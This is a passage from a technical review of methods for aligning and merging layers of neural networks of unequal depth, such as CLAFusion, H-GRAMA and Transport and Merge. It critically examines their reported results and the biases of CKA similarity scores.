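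The paper's most impressive result has the same problem. It comes from heterogeneous model transfer, in which Nguyen and colleagues copied weights from ResNet18 into ResNet34 and fused the result with the original ResNet34. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 18.32% with the older "longest chain" matching and 61.29% with CLAFusion's alignment. On CIFAR100, the corresponding accuracies were 5.14% and 12.56%.

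The 43-point gain is strong evidence that the old matching was bad for this purpose. But these are the same two architectures, so matching the first and last blocks of each stage, without computing any similarities, would have given the same 61.29%. Fine-tuning removed almost all of the difference, with final scores of 93.66% and 93.86%.

In the same experiment, the scores before fine-tuning were again misleading. With the old matching, plain averaging scored 37.49% before fine-tuning, about twice as much as OTFusion, but afterward it scored 93.38% against OTFusion's 93.66%. Comparing the best transfer result with the 93.52% for fine-tuning ResNet34 alone is not quite fair, because each transfer run could use the better of two learning rates.

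#### VGG networks

The VGG alignment is just as predetermined. Where the two anchors contradict each other, CLAFusion keeps the first, so VGG11's first two layers always match layers 1 and 3 of VGG13. Nguyen and colleagues compared this alignment with five others:

| Partners of the first two layers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 3 (CLAFusion)** | 82.03 | 90.64 |
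| **1 and 4** | 79.37 | 90.37 |
| **1 and 2** | 62.76 | 90.56 |
| **2 and 4** | 49.63 | 89.03 |
| **2 and 3** | 46.64 | 89.32 |
| **3 and 4** | 46.93 | 84.62 |

The last alignment gives the clearest sign that a bad alignment can do lasting harm. Even after fine-tuning, it lowers the score by six points and leaves the fused network well below the original VGG11, which scored 89.72%.

However, the bottom three alignments all leave VGG13's first layer unmatched, so they require inserting a layer before VGG11's first layer, where a ReLU would set the negative inputs to zero. The damage may therefore come from the inserted layer rather than the mismatch between trained layers. Among the three alignments that match the first layers, the final accuracies differ by only 0.27 points.

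#### Simple networks with a free choice

The digit classifiers with five and three hidden layers are a better test, because the anchors leave three candidates for the partner of B2. CKA chose A2, while matching by relative depth would choose A3. Nguyen and colleagues tried all three with different ways of balancing the layers:

| Alignment | Adding layers | Merging, by sum | Merging, by fraction |
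|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 2, 5), chosen by CKA** | 92.49 ± 2.64 | 94.00 ± 1.36 | 92.37 ± 2.94 |
| **(1, 3, 5), relative depth** | 90.88 ± 2.61 | 93.04 ± 2.44 | 89.57 ± 3.84 |
| **(1, 4, 5)** | 90.98 ± 2.35 | 93.06 ± 2.07 | 90.26 ± 2.84 |

The alignment chosen by CKA is the best in every column, beating relative depth by 1.0 to 2.8 points. I think this is the paper's best evidence for a computed alignment, but it is not strong. With five seeds and this much variation, a difference of 1.61 points is about one standard error if the runs are independent. Every fused network also did worse than both originals, which scored 96.95% and 97.75%, and the paper reports no results after fine-tuning.

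The advantage of (1, 2, 5) may come simply from B2 and A2 having the same width, not from any similarity in what the layers do. Both have 200 neurons, while A3 has 100 and A4 has 50. OTFusion can match 200 neurons one-to-one with 200 others, but it has to blend neurons when the widths differ. Matching layers by their number of neurons alone finds the same alignment as CKA. A fairer test would use networks whose layers all have the same width.

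As with the VGG networks, leaving A1 unmatched was much worse. Accuracy was between 79% and 83% with added layers and only 51% to 59% with merged layers. The erased negative inputs can't explain the result for merging, because merging doesn't insert anything. But merging has to fold A's first and widest layer into the next one, and the rough estimate of D seems to reduce accuracy most there.

### Merging segments without retraining

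Later work tried to avoid fine-tuning. *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* combines networks trained on different halves of the classes into one network meant to recognize them all. Its segment-wise alignment uses CLAFusion's recurrence, but maximizes similarity instead of minimizing cost. Each matched layer of the deeper network ends a segment. In the running example, (1, 2, 5) gives the segments A1, A2 and A3–A5, one for each layer of B.

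The method then also extends B with layers that do nothing. But it places them after the matched layer, while CLAFusion places them before it:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLAFusion** | B1 | B2 | copy of B2's output | copy of B2's output | B3 |
| **Segments** | B1 | B2 | B3 | copy of B3's output | copy of B3's output |

The two methods therefore average different weights from the same alignment. CLAFusion combines B3 with A5, while the segment method combines B3 with A3. In this example, the total similarity between each layer of A and the output opposite it is higher for the segment method (4.08) than for CLAFusion (3.48). The order matters because neuron matching then compares these outputs.

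The paper's other alignment, layer-wise, maximizes this kind of total directly. It assigns every layer of A to one layer of B, in order and without skipping any layer of B. It is thus a warping path that never advances in B alone. Every candidate path has one cell per layer of A, so maximizing similarity does not favour longer paths, whereas it does in H-GRAMA. In the running example, both alignments give the same segments. The printed recurrence seems to have an indexing error, because it can require the similarity between a layer of A and a nonexistent layer 0 of B.

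The paper tries two ways to combine neurons. One reorders the neurons of each network so that they match one-to-one. The other, "zipping", comes from *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (2023) and repeatedly merges the most similar pair of neurons, even if both are from the same network. The newer version of zipping continues until a chosen number of neurons remains, so the two layers can have different widths. ZipIt can also stop partway through the network and leave the later layers as separate branches, which avoids merging layers that have become too different.

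The table shows the accuracy over all classes, in percent:

| Networks and data | Segment-wise, reordering | Layer-wise, reordering | Segment-wise, zipping | Layer-wise, zipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet26 and ResNet50, CIFAR100** | 45.96 | 46.55 | 55.84 | 55.99 |
| **ResNet26 and ResNet50, CIFAR10** | 66.65 | 67.58 | 83.15 | 83.18 |
| **VGG13 and VGG19, CIFAR10** | 46.83 | 48.86 | 70.17 | 70.40 |
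| **ResNet34 and ResNet50, ImageNet** | 30.48 | 30.49 | 32.62 | 32.66 |

The layer-wise alignment does better in every comparison, but by at most 0.23 points with zipping. Replacing reordering with zipping adds between 2 and 23 points, so how neurons are combined matters far more here than which of the two alignments is used. The paper does not test the simplest rule, matching layers by relative depth, so it is unknown whether either alignment improves on it.

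On the two CIFAR datasets, the merged networks did about as well as merged networks of equal depth, and clearly better than the original networks, each of which can recognize only half of the classes. The paper reports similar success on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but its results there are weaker. The best merged network scored 32.66% over all classes, below both originals, which scored 36.70% and 37.28%. It was only slightly ahead when tested on each half of the classes separately, averaging 42.06% against 40.32% for the better original.

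As further evidence for the layer-wise alignment, the paper reports that matched blocks of ResNet50 and ResNet26 have an average similarity of 89.69%, compared with 88.24% for the segment-wise alignment. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the layer-wise alignment maximizes this average, so it could hardly have scored lower.

The paper also merged pairs of BERT models, after lengthening one model in each pair from 12 to 17 layers by repeating even-numbered layers. It measured the loss barrier, which is how far the error measure used in training rises above its average at the two ends on the straight line between two sets of weights. On six of eight language tasks, the barrier was lower than for plain averaging of two 12-layer models. This shows that the merging procedure can handle transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. But the repeated layers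 are spread fairly evenly over the model, so matching layers by relative depth would have been nearly correct, and the experiment can't show that the search was needed.

### Merging graph networks

H-GRAMA, from *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, merges networks that differ in design as well as in depth. It first rewrites every layer as a mixture of five basic operations, such as averaging over a node's neighbours. This gives the two networks a common set of parameters to combine.

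Instead of matching neurons, H-GRAMA rotates one layer's activations onto the other's. Let U_A and U_B be the pre-activations of two matched layers. H-GRAMA looks for the matrix R that makes

‖U_A R − U_B‖²

as small as possible, under the condition that R preserves lengths and angles as far as the two widths allow. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of U_AᵀU_B is PΣQᵀ, then R = PQᵀ.

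The Procrustes map suits an alignment based on CKA. The singular values in Σ measure how strongly the two layers' activations are related. For centred activations, the numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values, while the quality of the Procrustes fit depends on the sum of the singular values themselves. The two measures differ, but layers with a high CKA tend to have a good map between them.

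H-GRAMA then converts each weight matrix W of network A to R_inᵀ W R_out, where R_in is the map for the layer's inputs and R_out the map for its outputs. It averages the converted weights with those of network B. Each network's share of the average varies by layer and depends on how confident that network's predictions are, so the method needs no labels. For networks of unequal depth, the pseudocode only has an instruction to pad the shallower one, with no details of how to do it.

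In the experiments, each pair of networks learned from different nodes of the same graph. Retention is the merged network's accuracy on one parent's test nodes, divided by that parent's own accuracy. The table gives the lower of the two retention values on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. All layers have 64 neurons, and GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN are four common designs:

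| Networks A and B | 2 and 2 layers | 2 and 3 layers | 3 and 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GCN, GraphSAGE** | .80 | .83 | .78 |
| **GCN, GAT** | .89 | .94 | .68 |
| **GraphSAGE, GAT** | .86 | .90 | .75 |
| **GCN, GIN** | .90 | .37 | .43 |
| **GraphSAGE, GIN** | .83 | .47 | .52 |
| **GAT, GIN** | .52 | .54 | .32 |

Merging a two-layer GCN with a two-layer GIN keeps 90% of the weaker network's accuracy, but adding a third GIN layer reduces this to 37%. The paper attributes the drop to GIN, whose layers each contain a small network that a linear map cannot capture. The table partly supports this. Without GIN, a third layer in network B does not lower retention, but a third layer in network A lowers it in all three pairs. The values vary a lot between the five seeds, with standard deviations of up to .26, so the smaller differences mean little.

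The alignment could also be at fault. The anchors match the inputs and the last layers, which leaves only the middle layer of the two-layer network free. Its relative depth is 1/2, equally far from the two candidates in the three-layer network, at 1/3 and 2/3, so the match depends on CKA. This makes H-GRAMA one of the few fusion methods where the similarity matrix affects the alignment. With only two candidates, it would have been easy to merge the networks both ways and check whether CKA had given the better match, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

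The paper's general claims are also more favourable than its detailed results. It reports an average retention of .87 for Cora without listing the configurations, but the 18 values listed above have an average of .69. It also claims at least 70% retention at unequal depths on two other datasets, Actor and Amazon-Ratings, but one merger of GAT and GIN on Amazon-Ratings retained only 26%. The method does save time, though. On a larger citation network, the merged networks ran between 1.13 and 1.91 times as fast as both parents together.

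### Merging language models

CLAFusion could not fuse transformers, because there was no good way to average their attention modules. Cui and colleagues have since merged transformers of different sizes with their method Transport and Merge. It uses the smoothed transport plans described earlier and keeps the three largest weights in each row of the layer plan, so each layer of the small target model can draw on up to three layers of the large source model.

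For layer l of the target, the new weights are

W_A + α × mask × (Σ P(l, m) Q_out W_B Q_inᵀ − W_A)

The sum runs over the source layers m. P is the layer plan, and Q_out and Q_in are the neuron plans for the layer's outputs and inputs. The mask limits the change to the 128 most active neurons in each module, and α sets the strength of the change. Values of α between .05 and .15 worked best, so even the selected neurons keep most of their original weights. An optional adaptation stage then trains the target's own weights while the transferred part stays frozen.

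Taken literally, this formula would transfer almost nothing. In a balanced neuron plan for a layer with 2,000 neurons, each row sums to 1/2,000. The formula applies two such plans, then multiplies by layer weights that sum to at most 1/16 in a 16-layer target. The transported weights would be at least 64 million times smaller than the largest source weight, so the formula would only shrink the selected neurons' weights by the fraction α. The code presumably rescales the plans, but the paper does not mention it. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to know the scale, because it also determines how much a layer with an uncertain match receives.

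The reported results are mostly positive. On a Malay exam with five subject groups, the average score rose from 41.7% for the original target to 44.5% after merging and 46.5% after adaptation. On a set of Thai mathematics problems, the score rose from .50 to .64 and then .72. The gains were smaller on four Indonesian tests, where merging alone added between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and in Cantonese, where the average rose from 25.26% to 27.44% after adaptation, close to chance on four-option questions.

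Some of the gain after adaptation must come from ordinary training, because this stage uses 2,000 examples in the target language or subject. Cui and colleagues report that their method also beats training alone and distillation, but only in normalized scores, which don't show the size of the difference.

They also varied the size of the source model for the Malay exam. After adaptation, the average was 45.9% with a source of 1 billion parameters, 46.5% with 8 billion and 46.9% with 32 billion. The smallest source is about the same size as the target and comes from the same family, so the two probably have the same number of layers. Using it still raised the average by 4.1 points, compared with 4.8 for the 8-billion-parameter source. Most of the improvement on this test therefore does not depend on correctly matching the layers of models of different depths.

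## What an alignment can show that relative depth does not

Fused networks are a poor test of an alignment, because fine-tuning can repair most of the damage from a bad match. A more direct test is to compare the alignment with matching by relative depth, which uses only the two layer counts and spreads one network's layers evenly over the other's, in order. The alignment adds information only where it departs from this even spacing.

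### Four kinds of departure

A stretch occurs when one network uses a larger share of its layers for some stage of the computation than the other does. In the running example, the warping path matches A's last three layers to B3, which suggests a stretch after A2.

One network may also contain a block of layers with no counterpart in the other, because the block does either something extra or almost nothing. Layers that do something extra should resemble no layer of the other network. Layers that do almost nothing resemble the layer before them, so a warping path shows them as a stretch, with several layers matched to one. The alignment alone therefore doesn't show whether A5 continues the work of A3 or merely passes it on.

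A shift means that both networks go through the same stage at different depths. For example, networks P and Q are equally deep, but Q does in its third layer what P does in its second. A break in order means that two networks perform two stages in opposite orders.

No single algorithm can express all four:

| | One-to-one, in order | Warping path | Gap penalties | Balanced transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
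| **Stretch** | As a gap | Yes | As a gap | No |
| **Block with no counterpart** | In the deeper network only | No | Yes | No |
| **Shift** | Only at unequal depth | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Break in order** | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column follows from the uniform totals. With these totals, the only plan without crossings is the relative-depth overlap, so a balanced plan can differ from relative depth only by crossing matches. The optimal balanced plan does cross matches in the variant of the running example where B2 and A5 have a similarity of .86. All of A5's weight goes to B2, while B3's weight comes from A3 and A4.

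Because the other algorithms in the table rule out crossings, it makes sense to look for them with greedy matching or transport first.

### How well relative depth holds

The broadest evidence is the band of higher similarity that Wolfram and Schein found around the diagonal for every pair of their 24 language models. For a network with n layers and a shallower one with m, the band contains layers i and j if

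j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

They compared each matrix with 100,000 scrambled versions, built from blocks of 5 by 5 cells so that neighbouring layers stayed alike. The largest p-value for any pair of models was .0048 with these blocks, and .0154 when the blocks were 10 by 10.

This is strong evidence of a shared order, but the band is very wide. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, it includes 49 of Llama's 80 layers for each Mistral layer, or 61% of the matrix. Every one-to-one alignment that keeps the order and uses all of Mistral's layers fits inside it, so the test can't distinguish an alignment that spreads Mistral's layers evenly across Llama's from one that is severely stretched.

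Wolfram and Schein describe a compression for this pair that would be such a stretch, and they call the pattern typical. The first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one-to-one, regardless of model size. Their explanation is that every model has to parse its input, while the middle layers may do more abstract work that a small model can do in fewer layers. They saw this pattern in the similarity matrices and did not compute an alignment, so the amount of compression is unknown.

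Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a more even pattern. They wanted to know whether deeper models perform new computations or spread the same ones over more layers. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured the relative error

‖h − f(h′)‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the large model's activation, h′ the small model's, and f the map. New computations should be hard to predict from the small model. Instead, layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, and they concluded that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one.

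The design is sensible, but it covers only one pair of models from the same family, and the evidence is again a visible diagonal rather than a measured distance from relative depth. The relative error could also miss new computations. In these models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and h is the whole sum. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of Llama-3.1-70B mostly change this sum only slightly. If the same is true of Qwen, one of its later layers could add something new without raising the error much.

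The two studies are hard to reconcile in detail. If early layers correspond one-to-one, the large model does not stretch them. The disagreement may come from the measures or from the models, since 80 and 32 layers are an unusually large mismatch. An easy way to find out would be to compute warping paths for both pairs with the same measure.

#### Image classifiers

In an older study of image classifiers, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained ResNets with 14 to 164 layers and various widths on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each design, and compared their layers using linear CKA. Corresponding layers in networks of different designs were broadly at the same relative depth, but there was an important exception.

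The exception was the long runs of nearly identical layers in very deep or very wide networks. These runs differed greatly between networks, even between copies of one design trained from different seeds, and their size and position also varied.

Some of these layers were also redundant. When Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith deleted blocks one at a time from the middle stage of such a network, accuracy barely changed, whereas networks without the long runs lost accuracy. This departs from relative depth, since some layers do almost no work. Establishing it required deleting blocks, because an alignment would still have matched the redundant layers to some layers of the other network, and probably to different ones after retraining.

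#### Studies that assume relative depth

Some recent comparisons assume that layers at the same relative depth correspond. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares five language models at equal relative depths by correlating their tables of distances between texts. Averaged over the ten pairs of models, the correlation was between .33 and .45 in the middle of the networks and about .65 at the last layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 207 pairs of models from different families, drawn from 23 models, in a space derived from Jacobians (tables of derivatives). Their similarity, measured by a corrected version of CKA, rose from .50 at the first block to .78 between 60% and 87% of the depth.

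Low agreement in such a study may mean that the models represent the texts differently at that stage, or that relative depth paired the wrong layers. If the same stages take up different shares of each model's depth, the pairing would be furthest off in the middle, since the first and last layers are fixed. Wolfram and Schein instead matched each layer to the most similar layer in the other model and found no dip in similarity in the middle, which fits the second explanation. But they used other models and another measure, so this is only weak evidence.

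Matching layers by relative depth may also work better for some models than for others. *Contravariance Theory* reviews earlier work and concludes that language models often align by relative depth, but that the model family, the training objective and the fine-tuning task matter substantially. In one study it cites, two fine-tuned models had one cluster of similar early layers and another of similar late layers. In a similarity matrix like that, only the border between the clusters gives much information about the alignment.

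#### Learned layer maps

Sudakov and colleagues tested relative depth most directly, on 42 ordered pairs of language models with 16 to 36 layers. Their method, MATCHA, learns a table of weights that says how much each source layer contributes to each target layer. The weights can change with the input. It learns a single map between the two models' features at the same time and applies it to every layer. The table shows how often the true activation was the nearest neighbour of the predicted one:

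| | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MATCHA** | .833 | .847 | .808 |
| **Relative depth** | .727 | .757 | .686 |
| **CKA weights** | .544 | .634 | .567 |

MATCHA's weights mostly lie near the relative-depth line but curve away from it in the middle, especially when the models differ in depth. This looks like evidence of stretching. But MATCHA beats relative depth by .106 even when both models have 28 layers, so correcting for unequal depth can't be the main source of its advantage.

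The advantage may not come from a better fixed alignment either. Sudakov and colleagues also trained two versions whose layer weights stay the same for every input, as in an ordinary alignment. These versions scored .368 and .340 on another measure, the overlap between a text's five nearest neighbours before and after mapping. Both did worse than relative depth, whose published results average .386 over all 42 pairs, while MATCHA scored .422.

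This result suggests that the correspondence between layers varies from text to text, in which case a single alignment is an average that may fit few texts exactly. It doesn't prove that relative depth is the best fixed alignment, because at least one of the two versions could have learned the relative-depth map and scored about as well, so training must have settled on something worse.

Sudakov and colleagues also tried a transport method based on the work of Shah and Khosla and of Cui and colleagues. They used the mapped activations to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. Transport scored .642, .639 and .652 for the three groups in the table, where .5 is chance, and relative depth scored slightly higher, at .646, .654 and .664. These scores don't isolate the effect of how layers are matched, because the transport method also matches features by transport, whereas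 the relative-depth version trains a feature map.

It is not yet known whether aligning large language models with a warping path or a transport plan is more accurate than using relative depth, because no published study seems to have compared them on independently trained models while keeping everything else the same. Wang and colleagues' test with POSA comes close, but it mostly compared a model with its own derivatives. The CLAFusion experiment that favoured (1, 2, 5) over (1, 3, 5) used small digit classifiers.

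### Testing a claimed departure

The obvious statistic is how much an alignment increases total similarity, or reduces total cost, compared with matching layers by relative depth. For warping paths, one first has to decide how relative depth matches every layer. In the running example, A2 lies exactly halfway between B1 and B2, and A4 halfway between B2 and B3. The four ways of breaking these ties give paths with costs from 1.17 to 1.67, compared with .92 for the best path. The fair comparison is with the lowest-cost path of the four, which gives a reduction of .25.

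All of this gain comes from matching A3 to B3 instead of B2. The stretch in the running example therefore depends on one layer.

The chosen path will also score at least as well as the relative-depth paths, because the search includes them. With noisy similarities, it will nearly always score slightly better. A simple remedy is to choose the path using half of the inputs and calculate the gain on the other half. If the path departs from relative depth only because of noise, the gain on the other half will be around zero or negative.

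#### The cost of the alternatives

In a large matrix, the best and next-best paths usually differ by only a cell or two, so the margin between them is tiny even when the path's overall shape is certain. A better way to judge certainty is to calculate, for every cell, how much worse the best path through that cell is than the best path overall.

This takes two runs of dynamic time warping, one from the start and one backwards from the end. Adding the two results for a cell and subtracting the cell's own cost, which both runs include, gives the cost of the cheapest path through it. Subtracting the overall minimum, .92, gives the extra cost:

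| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | 0 | .30 | .95 | 1.75 | 2.70 |
| **B2** | .40 | 0 | .25 | .60 | 1.20 |
| **B3** | 1.55 | .50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros mark the best path. The smallest other entry is .25, for matching A3 to B2, the match that relative depth requires. In a real matrix, a wide area of near-zero entries would mean the data do not determine the alignment there.

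#### A summary of the shape

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports the share of pairs of adjacent layers that have the same partner, and also R², which measures how well a straight line fits the partners' layer numbers. In the running example, the warping path matches A1 to A5 with layers 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which gives an R² of .78 and a share of one half. The optimal relative-depth path matches them with layers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which gives an R² of .89 and the same share.

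The stretch doesn't change the share here, because any path that gives each of A's five layers one partner and visits all three layers of B repeats a partner twice. The stretch does change R², but only slightly, and a constant shift wouldn't change R² at all because a shifted line is still straight. The average difference in relative depth between matched layers is a better summary, since both a stretch and a shift increase it.

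#### Other inputs and other training runs

A departure from relative depth should also appear with different input texts. The usual method, drawing a new sample with replacement, makes every pair of layers look more alike, because a text drawn twice is its own nearest neighbour in both networks. Drawing smaller samples without repeats is safer. Wolfram and Schein's scrambling test resampled cells of the matrix rather than texts, so it doesn't show how much their pattern depends on the sample.

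An alignment computed from one kind of text may not hold for another. When they used random strings of 100 characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled each other, apparently because they grouped strings by their last few characters. When one model read English books and the other read German translations, only a weak diagonal remained.

Training the same design from different random seeds shows how much noise there is in an alignment. The resulting networks have the same depth, and at least in small networks, each layer should match the layer with the same number in the other copy. If an algorithm finds a stretch between two such copies, a stretch of the same size between two different designs is not evidence of a real difference. Ten copies of each design would give 100 alignments between the designs, and a real departure from relative depth should appear in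 most of them. This is rarely practical for large language models, because developers seldom train the same model more than once.

#### Planted departures

A reliable way to check an alignment algorithm is to run it on a case with a known answer. Inserting blocks that pass their input on unchanged, as CLAFusion does with ResNets, creates such a case.

Inserting eight empty blocks after layer 8 of a 32-layer network moves the old layer 9 to position 17, while relative depth predicts position 11. Spreading the eight blocks evenly would leave relative depth almost correct, so the test would not show whether an alignment does better.

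Comparing the lengthened network with the original is too easy, however, because the matching layers are exact copies. If two copies of the network are trained from different seeds and one is then lengthened, the correct alignment is still known, but the similarities between layers are realistic. An algorithm that can't find the inserted blocks in this test is unlikely to succeed on two unrelated models. The same test works with deleted layers. Wang and colleagues used models of this kind, but their scores don't show whether POSA located the missing layers.

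### Joining the networks at the matched layers

Similar activations do not prove that two layers are interchangeable. A functional test is to run one network up to some layer, convert its activations with a fitted map, and feed the result into the remaining layers of the other network. In the running example, the warping path implies that B3 can follow A2, while relative depth implies that it should follow A3. If the join after A2 works better, despite using one layer fewer, that is good evidence for the computed match. Both joins need the same kind of map, because a very flexible map can compensate for a wrong match.

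*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports a related test for two models of unequal depth, Qwen2.5-7B with 28 layers and Llama-3-8B with 32. It fits linear maps between their activations on 4,000 multiple-choice questions, then uses the target model's output head, the part that turns activations into words, to generate answers to 100 other questions from the mapped activations. The paper tries six depths in each direction and finds that the method works only near the top of the networks, a result it calls "effectively a step function in depth".

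This shows that the last layers correspond closely enough for practical use, but it provides little evidence about the middle layers, where Wolfram and Schein saw compression. An output head normally takes the last layer's activations as input, and a middle layer may not contain the answer yet, so it could fail this test even when matched to the right layer. A fairer test would feed the middle layer's mapped activations into the next layer of the other model. Using that test to compare the computed match with the relative-depth match would help answer the open question about large models.

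Experiments by Csordás and colleagues suggest an easier check. When they skipped layers in the second half of Llama-3.1-70B, the computations for later words barely changed, whereas skipping earlier layers had large effects. The transition is fairly abrupt and lies near the middle. One could locate this transition in two models separately, without comparing their activations, and see whether the alignment pairs the two transitions. If it does so even though they lie at different relative depths, the alignment shows a correspondence that can't be found by matching layers by relative depth.

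## How the choice of similarity measure changes the alignment

Every algorithm described so far takes a table of scores as input, so its result depends on the measure used to compute them. But changing the measure does not always change the alignment, because each algorithm is insensitive to certain changes in the scores.

### What each algorithm ignores

Greedy matching uses only the ranking of the scores within each row, so squaring all the CKA scores, or applying any other strictly increasing function to them, doesn't change any of the matches.

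The best one-to-one, order-preserving alignment stays the same if we add a constant to all the matching costs of one layer in the shallower network. Every alignment matches that layer exactly once, so all the total costs change by the same amount. Adding a constant to the costs of a layer in the deeper network can change the best alignment, because some alignments skip that layer.

Adding a constant to all of one layer's similarity scores doesn't change the balanced transport plan, whichever network the layer is in, because the total weight on each layer is fixed. A measure that inflates one layer's similarity to every layer of the other network equally therefore distorts greedy matching but not a balanced plan.

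Either change can alter which warping path is best, because warping paths vary in length. In the earlier example with networks P and Q, the best path had four cells and a total cost of .47, while matching the layers by number took three cells and had a total cost of .72. Adding .30 to the cost of every cell changes these totals to 1.67 and 1.62. Matching by number then has the lower total, so the alignment no longer shows the shift between the two networks.

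A nonlinear rescaling of the similarity can change the alignment found by any of these algorithms except greedy matching. For example, CKA is the cosine of the angle between two layers' tables of input similarities, so the angle, arccos(CKA), is a reasonable alternative to 1 − CKA as a cost. Suppose that two layers of B are unmatched, and that the best partner for the earlier one is so late in A that only a poor partner is left for the later one. Choosing that best partner gives similarities of .90 and .30, while another alignment gives .62 and .60. With 1 − CKA, the second alignment has a slightly lower total cost, .78 against .80. With the angle, the first has the lower total, 1.72 against 1.83 radians. The angle favours very close matches because it falls by .45 radians when a similarity rises from .90 to 1, but by only .11 when one rises from .30 to .40.

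The same change affects the running example. With the angle as the cost, the cheapest balanced plan, in fifteenths, is:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

B1 now shares its weight with A3 (similarity .30) instead of A2 (.70). The transport plan also contains a crossing, which someone could mistake for a difference between the networks. The anchored one-to-one alignment and the warping path stay the same.

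Some distortions depend on the type of layer. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional and deconvolutional ones, so it discusses only how the score varies in such cases. Balanced transport would cancel the underestimate if it were the same for every layer that a given layer is compared with, but it depends on the types of both layers, so no algorithm removes it. Aligning each type separately, as CLAFusion does, avoids the problem.

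### A few directions or inputs can dominate CKA

CKA adds up squared covariances, so directions in which the activations vary a lot count for much more than their share of the variance. Suppose that two layers have one direction in common, with a standard deviation of 10. Each layer also has 100 other directions with a standard deviation of 1, and these are unrelated to those of the other layer. The common direction accounts for half of each layer's variance, but CKA is

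100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = .99

Without the common direction, it would be 0. Both numbers correctly describe the two layers, but they would lead to very different alignments.

A single unusual input can have the same effect. Two one-neuron layers with outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, −1, −1 on four inputs have a CKA of 0. If both neurons output 10 on a fifth input, their CKA rises to .91.

Unusual inputs can also lower CKA. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared a set of activations with a copy in which 2% of the inputs had been disturbed. As the disturbance grew, CKA fell almost to zero on both synthetic and real data, even though the other 98% were identical. Davari and colleagues, whose experiments inspired this test, had already shown that moving a subset of the points changes CKA, and that one can raise or lower it without changing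 what the network does.

Two measures based on nearest neighbours also fell almost to zero in the 2026 test. This is surprising, because moving a few points far away should leave most of the other points' neighbours unchanged. It may have happened because the test uses dot products to find neighbours, so a point with a huge activation can become the nearest neighbour of many others. Nearest-neighbour scores that use distances or angles may therefore be less fragile.

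The paper proposes ordinal measures instead, which use the order of the distances between inputs rather than their size. If such a measure compares inputs three at a time, about 94% of the triples contain none of the disturbed 2% of inputs, however large the disturbance is. This robustness is an advantage, but it does not show that ordinal measures align layers better.

### Too few inputs raise the score

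CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs and many neurons. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of unrelated random numbers, with N inputs and P₁ and P₂ neurons. It can be rearranged as

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (N + 1)/P₁) × (1 + (N + 1)/P₂))

Two unrelated layers should score about 0, but for layers with 4,096 and 8,192 neurons, sizes typical of large language models, the formula gives .96 with 200 inputs, .36 with 10,000 and .05 with 100,000. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions than random numbers do, so their scores are usually less biased.

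The bias comes from the diagonal of the table of input similarities, which holds each input's similarity to itself. With many random neurons, these entries are much larger than the rest, so the tables of any two layers look alike. This helps explain why CKA was still .65 after two rows were swapped in the earlier three-input example.

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. It first sets the diagonal to 0, then replaces every other entry a(i, j) with

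a(i, j) − r(i)/(n − 2) − r(j)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where n is the number of inputs, r(i) the sum of row i, and t the sum of the whole table. The score is again the cosine between the two tables. It can now be negative, and it averages about 0 for unrelated layers.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of neurons, from about .07 to .71 according to the formula, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

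#### The bias can choose the alignment

This bias is larger for wider layers, so it can change which layers match. A bias that raised every score equally would affect only alignments that use warping paths or gap penalties.

CLAFusion's digit classifiers illustrate the danger. The deeper network's layers have 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 neurons, and B2 has 200. With pure noise and 200 inputs, the formula gives B2 a score of .50 with A2, .41 with A3 and .32 with A4. The alignment would therefore be (1, 2, 5) with both anchors and (1, 2, 3) without them. Nguyen and colleagues obtained these same alignments with CKA in all but one run.

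The alignments could still reflect real similarity, since layers of equal width in two similar networks may well have similar functions. But the experiment does not distinguish real similarity from noise, and changing the number of inputs would not help, because the wider layer has the larger bias at any sample size.

Noise can even produce an orderly transport plan. If the layers of both networks get narrower with depth, the costs predicted by the formula satisfy the Monge condition, so the optimal balanced plan has no crossings. So a clean diagonal found with ordinary CKA is not always evidence that the layers share an order.

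In at least one study, debiasing CKA changed which network layers best matched which brain regions. Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of ResNet18 with brain scans of three people looking at 720 images. For V1, an early region of the visual cortex, ordinary CKA increased towards the later layers, even after they shuffled the images for the brain data, which destroys any real correspondence. With debiased CKA, the shuffled data scored about zero, and in the unshuffled data early brain regions were most similar to early layers and late regions to late layers, as earlier studies had found.

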